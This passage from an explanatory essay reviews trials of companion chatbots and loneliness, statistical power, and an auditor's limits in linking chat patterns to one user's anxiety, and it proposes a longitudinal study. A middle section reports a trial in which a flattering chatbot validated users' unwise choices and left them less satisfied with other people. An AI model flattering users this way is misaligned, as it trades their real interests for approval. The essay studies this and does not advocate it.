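The French result and the null result with the companion chatbot don't necessarily conflict. If each trial split its participants evenly, the companion chatbot trial, with 183 people, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, while the French trial could detect differences as small as about 0.05. So the chatbots may have had a similar, small effect in both trials that only the larger one could detect. An effect that small could be statistically significant in the French trial without making much difference to most people's lives.

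The French trial also doesn't show that the AI caused the harm. People in the control group had no daily task, while the others had to bring up something personal every day for four weeks. Doing that might make anyone dwell on their problems, even if they wrote in a journal instead. The other two trials handled this better because their control groups also had a task. People who would never otherwise confide in a chatbot may also react differently from those who choose to.

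Still, none of these trials found that weeks of chatting made people less lonely than the alternative. Zhang and colleagues cite several shorter studies in which companion chatbots did relieve loneliness. A conversation may help for an hour but not over a month, and reassurance may also help only briefly.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues at Microsoft, compared 89 people encouraged to use an AI socially for five weeks with 60 who carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the encouraged group. Growing attachment may lead to heavier use later, but it isn't in itself a decline in well-being.

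### The effect of flattering replies

An auditor can count minutes of use without reading the conversations, but needs a model judge to find flattery. A trial that randomised how the chatbot replied is therefore especially relevant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The 1,015 people in Cheng and colleagues' later reanalysis of oracle-style requests came from the three chatbot groups. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the experiment took place in early 2026.

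People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, so flattery could do more harm than in ordinary chats.

People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot (d = 0.20). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The flattered group was also almost as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

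Flattery didn't reduce the time people spent with others, and it made no difference to their mood over the three weeks compared with the other chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues think people began to judge their friends by a standard no friend could meet. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. It also made them feel more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

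Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on time spent with others when they compared two chatbots that took up similar amounts of time. The French trial, which compared daily chats with no assigned chats, found more isolation. Both results could be right, since chatting may reduce contact with other people whether or not the chatbot flatters.

The evidence on satisfaction is a little weaker than the evidence for the trial's main results. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome. They measured it in weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot didn't receive, so the result shows that a flattering chatbot was worse for satisfaction than a neutral one, but not that either was worse than no chatbot.

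An auditor reading the chat logs would have had the opposite impression, because users felt understood and found the advice helpful. The dissatisfaction appeared only in a survey about other people. When another 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

### From an average effect to one person's history

These experiments give an auditor some reason to take a high rate of flattery seriously, but not to conclude that a particular user is worse off. An average drop of 0.19 points could mean everyone is slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten drops by almost two points and nobody else changes. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for groups that were more affected, such as people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, and found none. This makes an evenly spread effect somewhat more plausible, although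 they may not have measured whatever makes people vulnerable.

Even less evidence links the man's pattern to harm. None of these studies counted repeated requests for reassurance, and his thirty answers weren't flattering. The best argument that those answers could harm him still comes from research on relatives who reassure people with OCD. Cheng and colleagues say they don't link oracle-style requests to dependence or weaker relationships. Karnam and colleagues measured how often people followed ChatGPT's suggestions, not whether they were better or worse off afterwards. Studies that began with harm, such as Moore and colleagues' analysis of 19 people's chats, can't show whether a pattern is more common among harmed users, because they include no unharmed users for comparison.

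An auditor can defend a statement such as "you ask about your heart four times as often as you did in spring, and repeated reassurance tends to keep anxiety going in people with OCD", but "ChatGPT is making your anxiety worse" needs evidence that nobody has yet collected.

### The study that is missing

To collect this evidence, researchers would have to recruit people before any harm had occurred and follow them for a year or more. Each month, participants would donate a new export from every chatbot they used and complete an anxiety questionnaire. Every few months, they would also see a clinician who had not read their chats. The researchers would publish their codebook and thresholds in advance, and whoever ran the model judge would not know the clinical results.

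They could then test both directions at once, comparing each person with their own earlier months:

anxiety next month = α_i + a × anxiety this month + b × repeated requests this month

requests next month = γ_i + c × requests this month + d × anxiety this month

Here α_i and γ_i are person i's usual levels. If b is positive, months with more repeated requests tend to come before months with more anxiety. If d is positive, anxiety tends to come before the requests, which is reverse causation. Both could be positive, in which case the man's worry and his questions would each increase the other.

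Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of users show chronic reassurance and their anxiety is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than everyone else's, researchers would need results from about 4,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same share dropped out as in the Character.AI follow-up, they would have to start with more than 11,000. By comparison, the four-country panel of ChatGPT donors has 1,252 people.

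Even a study of that size would reveal little about the most serious harms. If one user in 10,000 is seriously harmed in a year, researchers could expect less than one case among 4,200 people. Comparing the conversation histories of harmed and unharmed users would be more practical for studying these harms.

Following people would also not rule out the father's heart attack as an explanation, because it could cause both more questions in May and more anxiety in June. To test this, the researchers could randomly give half of the participants an assistant that points out when they repeat a question and helps them stop. Nobody would have to receive more reassurance than usual. If the participants with this assistant asked less and then became less anxious than the others, that would be good evidence that interrupting the pattern helps.
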